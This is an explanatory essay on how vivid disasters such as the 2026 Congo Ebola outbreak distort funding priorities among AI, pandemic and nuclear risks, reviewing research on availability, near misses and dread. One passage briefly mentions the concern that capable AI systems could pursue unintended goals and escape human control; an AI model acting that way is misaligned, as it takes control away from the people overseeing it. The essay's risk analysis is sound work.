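# How Recent Disasters Distort Priorities Among AI, Biological and Nuclear Risks

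## The task of comparing catastrophic risks after a disaster

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill millions of people or do lasting damage to civilisation. Advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war are all catastrophic risks, and some foundations and government offices work on all three. Their budgets are limited, so they have to choose how much to spend on each. They often make this choice soon after a disaster, when a board or minister is asking what they are doing about it and that risk is easier to picture than the others.

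In mid-May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no licensed vaccine. By 30 November the authorities had counted 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). On 18 November the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided that the outbreak was still an international emergency (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Earlier that month he had cited Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks as reasons to finish the pandemic treaty without delay (Euronews, *WHO chief*, 2026). *Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (Bharati, 2026) described the outbreak as a wake-up call for pandemic preparedness.

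An office that splits $100 million among the three risks now has to decide whether to move money towards biology. It may well be right to do so, because six thousand deaths are some evidence about biological risk, but it is hard to work out how much they should change the split.

### What each risk has done so far

Biological risk covers natural epidemics, pathogens that escape from laboratories, and pathogens that someone builds or releases on purpose. Influenza caused natural pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed from 2020, so an analyst can use past events to calculate a base rate, meaning how often such events have occurred. Engineered pandemics have no such history, so the count covers only part of the risk. The Ebola outbreak is also hard to place in this count, because it reached Kenya and Nigeria, but by mid-November neither was reporting new cases and each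 had started the 42-day countdown to declaring its outbreak over. A funder worried about worldwide pandemics can learn a good deal from Congo about detection and response, but less about how often a pathogen spreads worldwide.

Nuclear risk has a shorter record. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The rest of the record consists of near misses. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war at one in three. For 2022, Bunn cites an estimate by US agencies of a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025, India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale exchange of air combat, missiles and drones between nuclear-armed states. The probabilities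 for 1962 and 2022 are judgements, and the second depends on a condition, so they can't be added up like a count of epidemics. But Bunn points out that small yearly risks accumulate, and a risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 9.5 percent over a century. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as nuclear-news reported in *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026).

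AI has caused no mass-casualty catastrophe. The worry is that people will use AI systems to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or that very capable systems will act on goals their developers did not intend and escape human control. With no past catastrophes to count, analysts estimating the probability must rely on forecasts, smaller incidents and arguments about how things could go wrong. The risk also overlaps with the other two. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could help trigger a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. An office could reasonably classify a project on that problem as either AI or nuclear work.

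### Judging by what comes to mind

When people cannot count cases, they need a shortcut to judge how common something is. One is the availability heuristic, which is judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named it in *Availability* and tested it in ten studies.

In one of the studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of them belonging to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names they remembered recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Because the true difference was only one name, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size. The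 error was larger in another study, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate favoured first place by two to one, because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter than words that have it in third place.

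Tversky and Kahneman called ease of recall an "ecologically valid" clue to how often something happens, because frequent events are generally easier to remember than rare ones. In one experiment, they played people pairs of words for personality traits, repeating each pair up to four times. People judged how often each pair had occurred mostly accurately, though their answers leaned slightly towards pairs that naturally go together. Many deadly epidemics come to mind because there have been many, so someone who relies on those memories to judge another one more likely than a nuclear war in the next ten years is using a decent rule.

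Judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind fails when something other than frequency makes them easy to recall. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, name recency and emotional force as two such influences, and a disaster in last week's news has both. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that many readers would have felt that an accident was more likely after passing an overturned car, or that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one. They offered these as familiar experiences and ran no experiment on either.

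The film is the more interesting case for AI because it involves no real event. Tversky and Kahneman argued that when people regard a possible event as unique, they judge its likelihood by the stories they can construct. The event seems nearly impossible if they can't think of a plausible story, and probable if one story is compelling enough. People can therefore underestimate or overestimate a risk with no history, depending on which stories are in circulation.

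### Probability, severity, dread and marginal value

Much of the confusion after a disaster comes from treating probability, severity, dread and marginal value as one quantity. Probability is the chance that a catastrophe happens within some period. Severity is how much harm it would do. Judgments of severity depend partly on values, because someone who gives weight to future generations will rate human extinction as far worse than the deaths of most people alive. Dread is how frightening people find the risk, which psychologists measure with rating scales. Marginal value is how much good the next dollar or hour spent on the risk does, as opposed to the average one.

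A budget depends most directly on marginal value, and a larger risk need not deserve a larger budget. Take two invented risks that differ in probability and in how much work other people have already done on them:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster within ten years | 2% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths (chance times deaths) | 200,000 | 50,000 |
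| Share of the risk that the next $10 million removes | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths averted by that $10 million | 100 | 250 |

Risk A is four times as large as risk B, but the next $10 million would do two and a half times as much good if spent on B. This may be because earlier funders have already paid for the cheap and obvious work on A. Suppose they spent $1 billion and cut A's probability from 4 to 2 percent, averting 200,000 expected deaths, or 2,000 for every $10 million. A new funder who expected the next grant to match that average would overestimate its benefit by a factor of 20.

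B still should not get all the money, because its cheap work will run out too. The office should stop moving money to B once the next grant would do equal good on either side.

Suppose a disaster involving risk A justifies raising its estimated probability from 2 to 3 percent, a large increase. The next $10 million spent on A would then avert 150 expected deaths, which is still fewer than 250. If nothing else changed, the probability of A would have to exceed 5 percent before the next grant should go there. In practice, other things do change. Other donors may rush in and fund the best projects, or a government may suddenly agree to a measure it had refused for years. Either could matter more to the budget than the new probability.

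The table does not include dread, because horror at an event does not make it more likely or make a grant more effective. An office can still have good reasons to care about dread, since fear is itself a harm and frightened people may avoid hospitals or flee cities. But those effects belong in the estimate of severity, where someone can check them.

### Distortion in both directions

The warranted update is the change in a risk estimate that the evidence from a disaster justifies. It can be calculated, at least roughly. Distortion is the difference between the actual change in priorities and the change that the warranted update supports.

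Suppose the office with $100 million had been spending $40 million on biological risk and $30 million each on nuclear and AI risk. After the outbreak, its analysts conclude that the evidence supports $45 million for biology, with the extra $5 million coming equally from the other two. The board votes for $60 million and takes $10 million from each. The distortion is then plus $15 million for biology and minus $7.5 million each for nuclear and AI risk. If the board had changed nothing, the distortion for biology would have been minus $5 million, which is easy to overlook because nobody acted. If the evidence had supported $60 million, the same vote would have involved no distortion, so an observer can learn very little from the size of a reaction without knowing what allocation the evidence supports.

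The definition concerns changes to a budget, but the budget may already have been wrong before the disaster. If biology should have received $60 million all along, the board overreacted to the outbreak but still ended up with a better budget. Anyone judging a past decision should assess the reaction and the resulting budget separately.

Estimates made before the disaster also help, because people reconstruct them badly afterwards. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had not hired a watcher for its drawbridge. Participants were told to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Among those given only the information the city had had, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those also told that a flood had happened,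 57 percent found the city negligent. An office that asks in December how likely the outbreak looked in April will have the same problem.

The examples so far have mostly involved overreaction. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was at least as worried about underreaction, and drew on research into floods. In a 1962 study, the geographer Robert Kates interviewed people who lived or ran businesses on the flood plain of LaFollette, Tennessee. He concluded that they were "very much prisoners of their experience", with recent floods seeming to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Their precautions also faded. In *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, Travis describes business owners who stocked up on sandbags straight after a flood, later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interviews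 were unsure where the bags were. Expert estimates also conflicted, with one engineering calculation of the thousand-year flood coming out at one and a half times another source's maximum probable flood.

Protection against ordinary disasters can increase the damage from rare ones. Slovic and colleagues noted in the 1970s that the US government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936, while average yearly flood losses kept rising. Dams stopped ordinary floods, so people felt safe and built on the flood plain, which left more property exposed when a rare flood got past the dams. In 1972, flooding from Hurricane Agnes did over $3 billion of damage in an area of Pennsylvania with about 66 dams.

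Yudkowsky inferred from this that people do not extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, but treat the worst they have seen as the worst that can happen. Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak before 2026, for example, killed about 2,300 people, and a planner who took that as the limit would have prepared for well under half the present toll. Yudkowsky also suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never been through one. That is plausible, but the flood studies did not test it. Tversky and Kahneman's point about films is also evidence against it, since a gripping story can take the place of a missing precedent. For AI in particular, it seems unwise to assume in advance whether people underestimate or overestimate the risk.

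Distortion can also occur within a single budget line. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US aviation regulator banned box-cutters from aircraft, and Yudkowsky complained that people had learned a lesson about hijackers but none about surprise. He also cites a study that asked business students bound for Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 to cover only the flight home, while another offered $7.44 to cover the whole trip, including that flight, apparently because the narrower threat was easier to picture. An office that reacts to the Congo outbreak by funding only work on Bundibugyo virus may be making a similar mistake if surveillance for any new pathogen would do more good. But the focus on this virus may be right, because people are dying of it now and have no vaccine.

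### The order of the work

1. Separate the probability and severity of each risk from the dread it arouses.
2. Calculate how far the disaster should change the estimates.
3. Compare that with how people, firms and governments actually react to disasters.
4. Check where attention and money already go.
5. Collect better probability estimates, in a form that allows comparison across the risks.
6. Set the budget by the marginal value of spending on each risk.

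## Do vivid events bias estimates of how often things happen?

A board that wants to spend more on biology after the Congo outbreak may think a pandemic is more likely than it did in April, or its members may just be more worried. The difference matters because only the estimate can be checked against the evidence. The easiest way to find out is to ask each member for two separate ratings, one of the probability of a pandemic and one of how worried they are.

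Data gathered since 1978 support only part of the usual textbook claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate dull ones because the news is full of the dramatic ones. The claim rests mostly on one American study from that year.

### The study of 41 causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes of death with known yearly tolls in the United States. In their main test of absolute numbers, they asked 74 people recruited through a student newspaper advertisement to estimate how many Americans died of each cause in a year. As a starting point, they told 40 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. They dropped four people with extreme answers and took the geometric mean of the rest, which limits the influence of a few very large guesses.

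| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, car-accident group | Estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 2,768 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

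These numbers combine two errors. One is that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed about 8,200 times as many people as tornadoes did, but the car-accident group's estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 38. That group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, and the other group switched at about 250.

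People also misjudged some causes of death much more than others that were equally common. Tornadoes and lightning killed roughly equal numbers, yet one group put tornado deaths at five times lightning deaths and the other at seven times. Lichtenstein and colleagues measured this error by fitting a curve to each group's estimates and checking which causes lay above or below it. Tornadoes, floods, botulism, homicide, cancer and accidents lay above the curve, while asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stroke and heart disease lay below it. The two groups' deviations from their curves correlated at 0.91, so the deviations were not random noise.

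Only the second error needs vividness to explain it. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser point out in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* that a roughly accurate but unreliable memory would compress the range of estimates by itself. Someone who can't quite tell the causes of death apart will give estimates closer to a typical figure, which is too high for botulism and too low for heart disease. The starting figure also affected the answers, and people who had read the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. So when a survey finds that the public overestimates how often a rare catastrophe happens, the explanation may be unreliable memory or a number in the question rather than recent news.

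Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspaper coverage contributed to the second error. They checked the local daily in Eugene, Oregon, for alternate months of 1975, a total of 184 days, and found no reported deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. The number of deaths the paper reported from a cause predicted people's error about that cause better than anything else the researchers measured. Combs and Slovic found a similar slant in another newspaper in their 1979 study *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*. The link between coverage and error is only a correlation, and editors and readers may both be responding to whatever makes a tornado more gripping than asthma.

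Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried warning people. Before comparing 31 pairs of causes of death, 30 students read that publicity, memorable cases and ease of imagining a death lead to overestimates, and that they should try to resist this. They did no better than 22 students who had not read the warning. In a second test, students saw earlier participants' wrong answers to 19 pairs and tried to improve them. The 29 who also read an explanation of the likely biases got closer to the truth on 54 percent of their answers, against 52 percent for the 27 who did not. Telling a board about the availability heuristic before it votes will probably do little to reduce the bias.

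### Later data on dramatic causes

Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes above their curve were sensational and the ones below it were undramatic, but they never tested that difference statistically. Pachur (2024) tested it in *The perception of dramatic risks*, and also searched 816 articles for other studies that had used at least half of the same causes and measured both media coverage and people's estimates. The search found two such studies, one with 45 participants in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland.

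Pachur used remarks in the 1978 paper and in Combs and Slovic to classify 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, leaving out two that could not be classified this way. As a check, 250 people rated how dramatic they found each cause, and their ratings largely agreed with the classification. Pachur then ranked the causes in each country separately by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. A cause's relative rank is the share of the other causes that rank below it, and the distortion is the gap between its relative rank by media coverage (or by people's estimates) and its relative rank by actual deaths.

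Tornadoes ranked tenth from the bottom in actual deaths, a relative rank of 9/40, or 0.225. The 1978 car-accident group's estimates put them fourteenth from the bottom, a relative rank of 0.325, so the distortion is +0.10. For diabetes, the same calculation gives 0.625 minus 0.80, or −0.175. Ranks don't change when people squash the scale but keep the order, so the method ignores the first error and isolates the second. It also discards a lot of information. The group overestimated tornado deaths more than sevenfold, but this moved tornadoes up only four places.

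The table gives the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if drama affects the distortion than if it does not. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence of an effect, above 30 is very strong evidence, and below 1/3 is moderate evidence of no effect. The first number in each cell is based on the two-way sorting and the second on the ratings.

| Data | Drama distorts media coverage | Drama distorts people's estimates |
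|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 / 28,120 | 8.2 / 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 / 62 | 0.22 / 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 / 19,907 | 0.22 / 0.07 |
| All three together | 2,430 / 210,914 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

The media favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, though the German evidence is weak when Pachur sorts causes of death into two groups. People overestimated how often dramatic deaths happen only in the 1978 data. In Germany and Switzerland, there was at least moderate evidence that whether a death was dramatic made no difference to people's estimates.

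Drama may still matter. Pachur found eight more datasets that had estimates but no media measure, and across all eleven the Bayes factors were 0.40 and 0.67, which is inconclusive. The analysis that used drama ratings showed a small effect in the expected direction. The strong evidence against an effect comes from three fairly small samples and a deliberately conservative measure.

Pachur's three studies also asked participants about deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. Those deaths predicted participants' estimates even after allowing for actual frequency (Bayes factor 120), while media coverage did not (0.17). Relying on them may be sensible, since they tracked the true ranking somewhat better than media coverage did.

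Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk*, tested whether recalling examples affects estimates by asking 143 Americans to recall either two or eight people they knew who had died of a given cause. Asking for eight led to higher estimates of national deaths. But people could also infer from a request for eight examples that such deaths are common, so recall may not explain the whole increase. The median guess for homicide was 145,000 deaths a year, against an actual 19,362, while the guess for heart attacks was 10,000, against 111,777. Crime news may explain the high guess for homicide, but it wouldn't explain why people also guessed 75,000 for complications of medical care, which killed 3,203.

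Pachur limits the result to how often people think things happen. It does not rule out that the media affect how risky something feels, how concerned people are or what governments put on their agendas. The three studies also did not follow people through a disaster. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, a study of US Gulf Coast residents, came closer to doing that. Residents put the chance of storm damage or injury at 9.4 percent on average in quiet periods and 12.6 to 16.4 percent when storms were active in Florida or Texas. So estimates can change with events, although some of that rise was justified because a nearby storm makes damage more likely.

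### High estimates and careless choices

People can overestimate the chance of a rare event when asked about it and still act as though it will not happen. This depends partly on how they learned about the risk. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read the odds of a gamble, but too little when they learn by trying it repeatedly, which psychologists call decisions from experience.

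Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students choose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. Students always lost 3 points if they pressed one button. If they pressed the other, they had a 15 percent chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average loss was the same. From round 51, the students also estimated the chance of a 20-point loss on the next round. Their average estimate was 27 percent, although the loss had occurred in about 16 percent of rounds. At 27 percent, the risky button would lose them an average of 5.4 points per press, nearly twice as much as the safe one, yet they pressed it 80 percent of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the loss and gave it too little weight when choosing.

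Barron and Yechiam's explanation is that estimates and choices come from different processes. A rare loss stands out in memory, and ordinary error also tends to push small estimates up. Choices depend more on the last few rounds. Someone who goes by the last two rounds will have seen no loss about 72 percent of the time, and the risky button will then look safe. By the same arithmetic, a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has a 74 percent chance of not occurring during a 30-year career.

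Fear of losses cannot explain the pattern, because the pattern also appeared when the rare outcome was a prize. Students overestimated the chance of winning 18 points but mostly pressed the other button. Estimates still had some influence on choices. In a longer version with 40 students, those who thought the bad outcome was more likely pressed the risky button less often. However, the stakes were only a few dollars and students saw the result of every choice immediately, neither of which is true of funding work on nuclear war.

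Barron and Yechiam also studied a real danger, asking 85 Israeli students in 2002 about the suicide bombings of the previous two years. One group rated how cautious they were on different days, and the other rated the chance of another attack. On a five-point scale, caution averaged 3.56 the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. The judged chance of an attack showed the opposite pattern, at 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one. Attacks were in fact almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although the evidence for that difference is borderline. The students' caution was apparently a better guide to the danger than their stated beliefs. They answered from memory, and different people answered the two questions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people who act more cautiously think an event is more likely.

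### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. People often take it as a sign that they are safe, even though it is evidence that the danger is real. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers count near misses as successes, feel safer and then take more risk. If they are right, people can feel safer even when the calculated risk has not changed.

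Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had read about earlier lucky escapes were less likely to buy flood insurance. Both risk specialists and members of the public showed the effect.

Whether a near miss reassures or alarms people depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) ran experiments on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur judged later situations less dangerous and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Visible harm makes the second interpretation more likely. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley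 (2015) found that near misses without consequences made people more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves, while near misses with salient bad consequences did not reduce protection in the same way.

An independent experiment near Milan found part of the same pattern. In late 2018 a severe storm flooded much of northern Italy, but the Seveso river, which regularly floods Milan, stayed within its banks. In *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023) gave 241 residents a text about the river, which for some of them included this near miss. Those who read about it rated the flood risk at 3.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the others. The effect did not differ reliably between people in flood-prone districts and people elsewhere. Reading about the near miss had no direct effect on residents' plans to protect their homes,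 only an indirect statistical link through perceived risk and expected damage. The lower rating may not have been a mistake, since a river that stays within its banks during an exceptional storm may be somewhat safer than people had thought. The experiment had no measure of how far the rating should have fallen.

There is some disagreement about what changes. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, attributes the effect to a change in people's sense of the danger or the consequences, not in their estimate of likelihood. The Milan result fits Dillon's explanation less well, since both questions in the risk scale asked how often the river would flood or how likely it was to. Evidence from a real hurricane fits it better. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Florida residents while Dorian was approaching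 in 2019 and questioned 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, but the judged probability of a flood did not change significantly. Near misses also don't always make people complacent. Dillon describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, where Hurricane Bertha missed the state after people had evacuated. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

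### Risks with no personal sample

In Pachur's account, people can discount the news because they can rely on deaths in their own social circle. Almost nobody knows someone who died in a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Many people can recall acquaintances who died of COVID-19, but even ten such deaths are evidence about only one pandemic. Even for the ordinary causes of death in Efendić's experiment, people could think of no case in 62.5 percent of their judgments.

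It is unclear what people base their estimates on when they know of no cases in their own circle. They may rely on news and films, or they may start from the category they put the risk in. If they start from a category, someone who thinks of AI as another consumer technology would begin with a much lower figure than someone who thinks of it as a weapon. Hertwig and colleagues tested this possibility for ordinary causes of death and diseases, and found that it predicted judgments less well than recalled deaths did. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that drama has even more influence where good statistics are missing, and gave recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste as examples. That is plausible, but they could not test it without true frequencies for those hazards. Pachur's negative result for homicide and diabetes should not reassure a funder much about AI, pandemics or nuclear war,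 and the 1978 result from Lichtenstein and colleagues is not a good reason to assume that the funder's estimates are too high.

The research on experience suggests that a programme officer could misjudge the risk of nuclear war in either direction. An officer who reads that it has a 1 percent chance each year may give that number too much weight, because the information comes from a description. But having lived through decades without a nuclear war may lead the same officer to give the risk too little weight when dividing the budget. Nobody has run the button experiment with catastrophic risks, so it is hard to say which influence would be stronger.

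The evidence on near misses probably applies more directly, because near misses make up so much of the nuclear record. One official can take the Cuban missile crisis as proof that leaders step back from war in time, while another takes it as proof that they nearly failed to. The spread of the 2026 Ebola outbreak from Congo to Kenya and Nigeria can also be read in different ways. Some reassurance is justified if good surveillance and quick isolation stopped the virus in Kenya and Nigeria, but the outcome is a much weaker guide to what would happen next time if the first patients there happened to meet few people.

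## Measuring dread of AI, pandemics and nuclear war

A board member who is more worried about pandemics than in April may think that one would be terrible, that nobody could stop it, or that scientists don't understand it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to separate these reactions with the psychometric method. They ask people to rate many hazards on many scales, then use factor analysis to find the few dimensions behind the ratings. The main dimension is usually dread, which combines ratings of qualities such as how catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and frightening a hazard is. The second is unknown risk, which combines ratings of qualities such as how new, unobservable and poorly understood by science it is. Neither dimension includes the chance of a disaster, so a high dread score doesn't mean that a disaster is likely.

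### How to calculate a dread score

The researcher starts by choosing the hazards and the rating scales, then averages the answers so that each hazard has one number per scale. If three people rate their dread of a dam failure at 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, its dread rating is 6. These are invented averages for three hazards on four scales:

| | Dread | Fatal | Unknown to science | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
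| Dam failure | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Food additive | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Cycling | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The next step is to see which scales rise and fall together. Dam failure scores three points higher than the other two hazards on both "dread" and "fatal", so those scales have a correlation of 1. "Unknown to science" and "new" also have a correlation of 1, with the additive highest and cycling lowest on both. Neither "dread" nor "fatal" correlates with "unknown to science" or "new".

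Factor analysis replaces each group of correlated scales with a single dimension. A scale's loading is its correlation with that dimension, so "dread" and "fatal" have loadings of 1 on the first dimension and 0 on the second. In real data, loadings are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and the software gives each scale a different weight. A researcher chooses the name "dread" for the first dimension after seeing which scales have high loadings on it.

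Dam failure's dread rating is 2 points, or 1.41 standard deviations, above the average for the three hazards, so its dread score is +1.41. The other two hazards each score −0.71. On the unknown dimension, dam failure scores 0, the additive +1.22 and cycling −1.22. On a map with dread running left to right and unknown risk running upwards, dam failure is on the right, the additive at the upper left and cycling at the lower left.

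These scores depend on which hazards are in the set. If the researcher replaced cycling with nuclear war, and people gave nuclear war a 7 for dread, dam failure's standardised rating on that scale would drop from 1.41 to 0.39 even if everyone rated dam failure the same as before. Comparing AI's dread score from one study with nuclear war's from another is therefore a mistake. Three hazards are also far too few for a real study, because two dimensions will always fit three hazards perfectly.

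### The early maps

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues introduced the method in 1978, when they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then compared League members with students, members of a business club and experts. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant they considered an item twenty times as risky as that one. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, club members ranked it eighth, and experts considered it much less risky.

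Slovic and colleagues found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately, but Slovic and colleagues could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from four things: how much people dreaded the hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

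All the groups also rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. The experts largely agreed with everyone else on these ratings. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, including how involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded it seemed. But none of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk ratings. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which features of nuclear power should count as risk.

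They also disagreed about facts. Almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in a given year. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because prompt deaths exclude later cancers, but this would explain answers in the hundreds of thousands only if people expected a great many cancers.

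Slovic's 1987 article "Perception of Risk" mapped 81 hazards using 18 characteristics. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power were at the high end of the dread dimension. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Slovic also linked a hazard's place on the map to the signal value of an accident, meaning what the accident indicates about future harm.

The second dimension, unknown risk, is based on ratings of how new, visible and well understood a hazard is, not how likely it is. People can understand a danger well and also think it likely. Readers sometimes mistake this dimension for probability. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, for example, treats unknown risk as a judgment of probabilities and gives nuclear war as a case of high dread and low perceived probability.

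In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study and found that the same two dimensions still accounted for the ratings. Dread had more influence than in 1978 and depended more on whether people could control or refuse the risk. Nuclear energy was still among the most dreaded hazards, but nuclear war was not among the hazards rated.

### Newer ratings of the three risks

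*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the largest recent collection of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk. In one group, 1,506 people each rated how risky 100 of the sources were. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 sources on the psychometric scales, giving each source about 47 ratings per scale, enough to make the averages quite reliable.

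Artificial intelligence and nuclear energy are both on the list, but the article gives no separate scores for them, or for a pandemic or nuclear war. An analyst who wants those scores can look in the data files that Hussain and colleagues have put online. Any score for AI there is out of date, because data collection ended on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. At that time, people had recent experience of COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine but very little of capable AI.

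The two-dimensional map looks weaker in this larger set. Two dimensions accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the psychometric ratings, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first looked like dread and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people found a hazard. The second did not match unknown risk well, because some of the scales for novelty and knowledge were related at least as strongly to the first.

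Together, the scales explained 81.8 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues raised this to 91 percent by adding a model trained on free associations, the words people produce when they see a cue word. The model added information about emotion and about how common or familiar a word is. An office that surveys its board could take a few more minutes to ask for the first words that come to mind as well as for ratings.

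Recent surveys about AI mostly measure things other than dread. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of them on how likely they were within ten years, how personally risky and how useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging whether a development was good or bad, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much.

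*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found the opposite gap in perceived likelihood, with American voters judging harms to society from AI significantly more likely than AI experts did. The two results are compatible, because this survey covered 18 scenarios of serious harm, while Brauner and colleagues included many ordinary or welcome developments. Experts may expect AI to do more in general but cause fewer disasters. Neither survey can settle which group is right. According to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), a gap between experts and the public may reflect either a public misconception or a concern that experts have neglected.

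Ratings of "AI" also depend on what people have in mind. The voters' scenarios included terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers, which someone else might classify as biological or nuclear risks. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports a factor analysis in which existential and immediate AI risks fell on separate factors. A single score for "artificial intelligence" may therefore average one person's worry about biased software with another's worry about extinction, so a funder of work on loss of control should ask about that risk specifically.

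The best recent data on nuclear war come from repeated surveys of the same people. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, surveyed 397 Italians three times during the first six months of the war in Ukraine, measuring their feelings about nuclear war and how probable they thought it was. They also analysed headlines in Italian online newspapers. People's feelings followed the emotional tone of the headlines, which became significantly less fearful between March and May, while their probability judgments declined steadily as the amount of war news fell.

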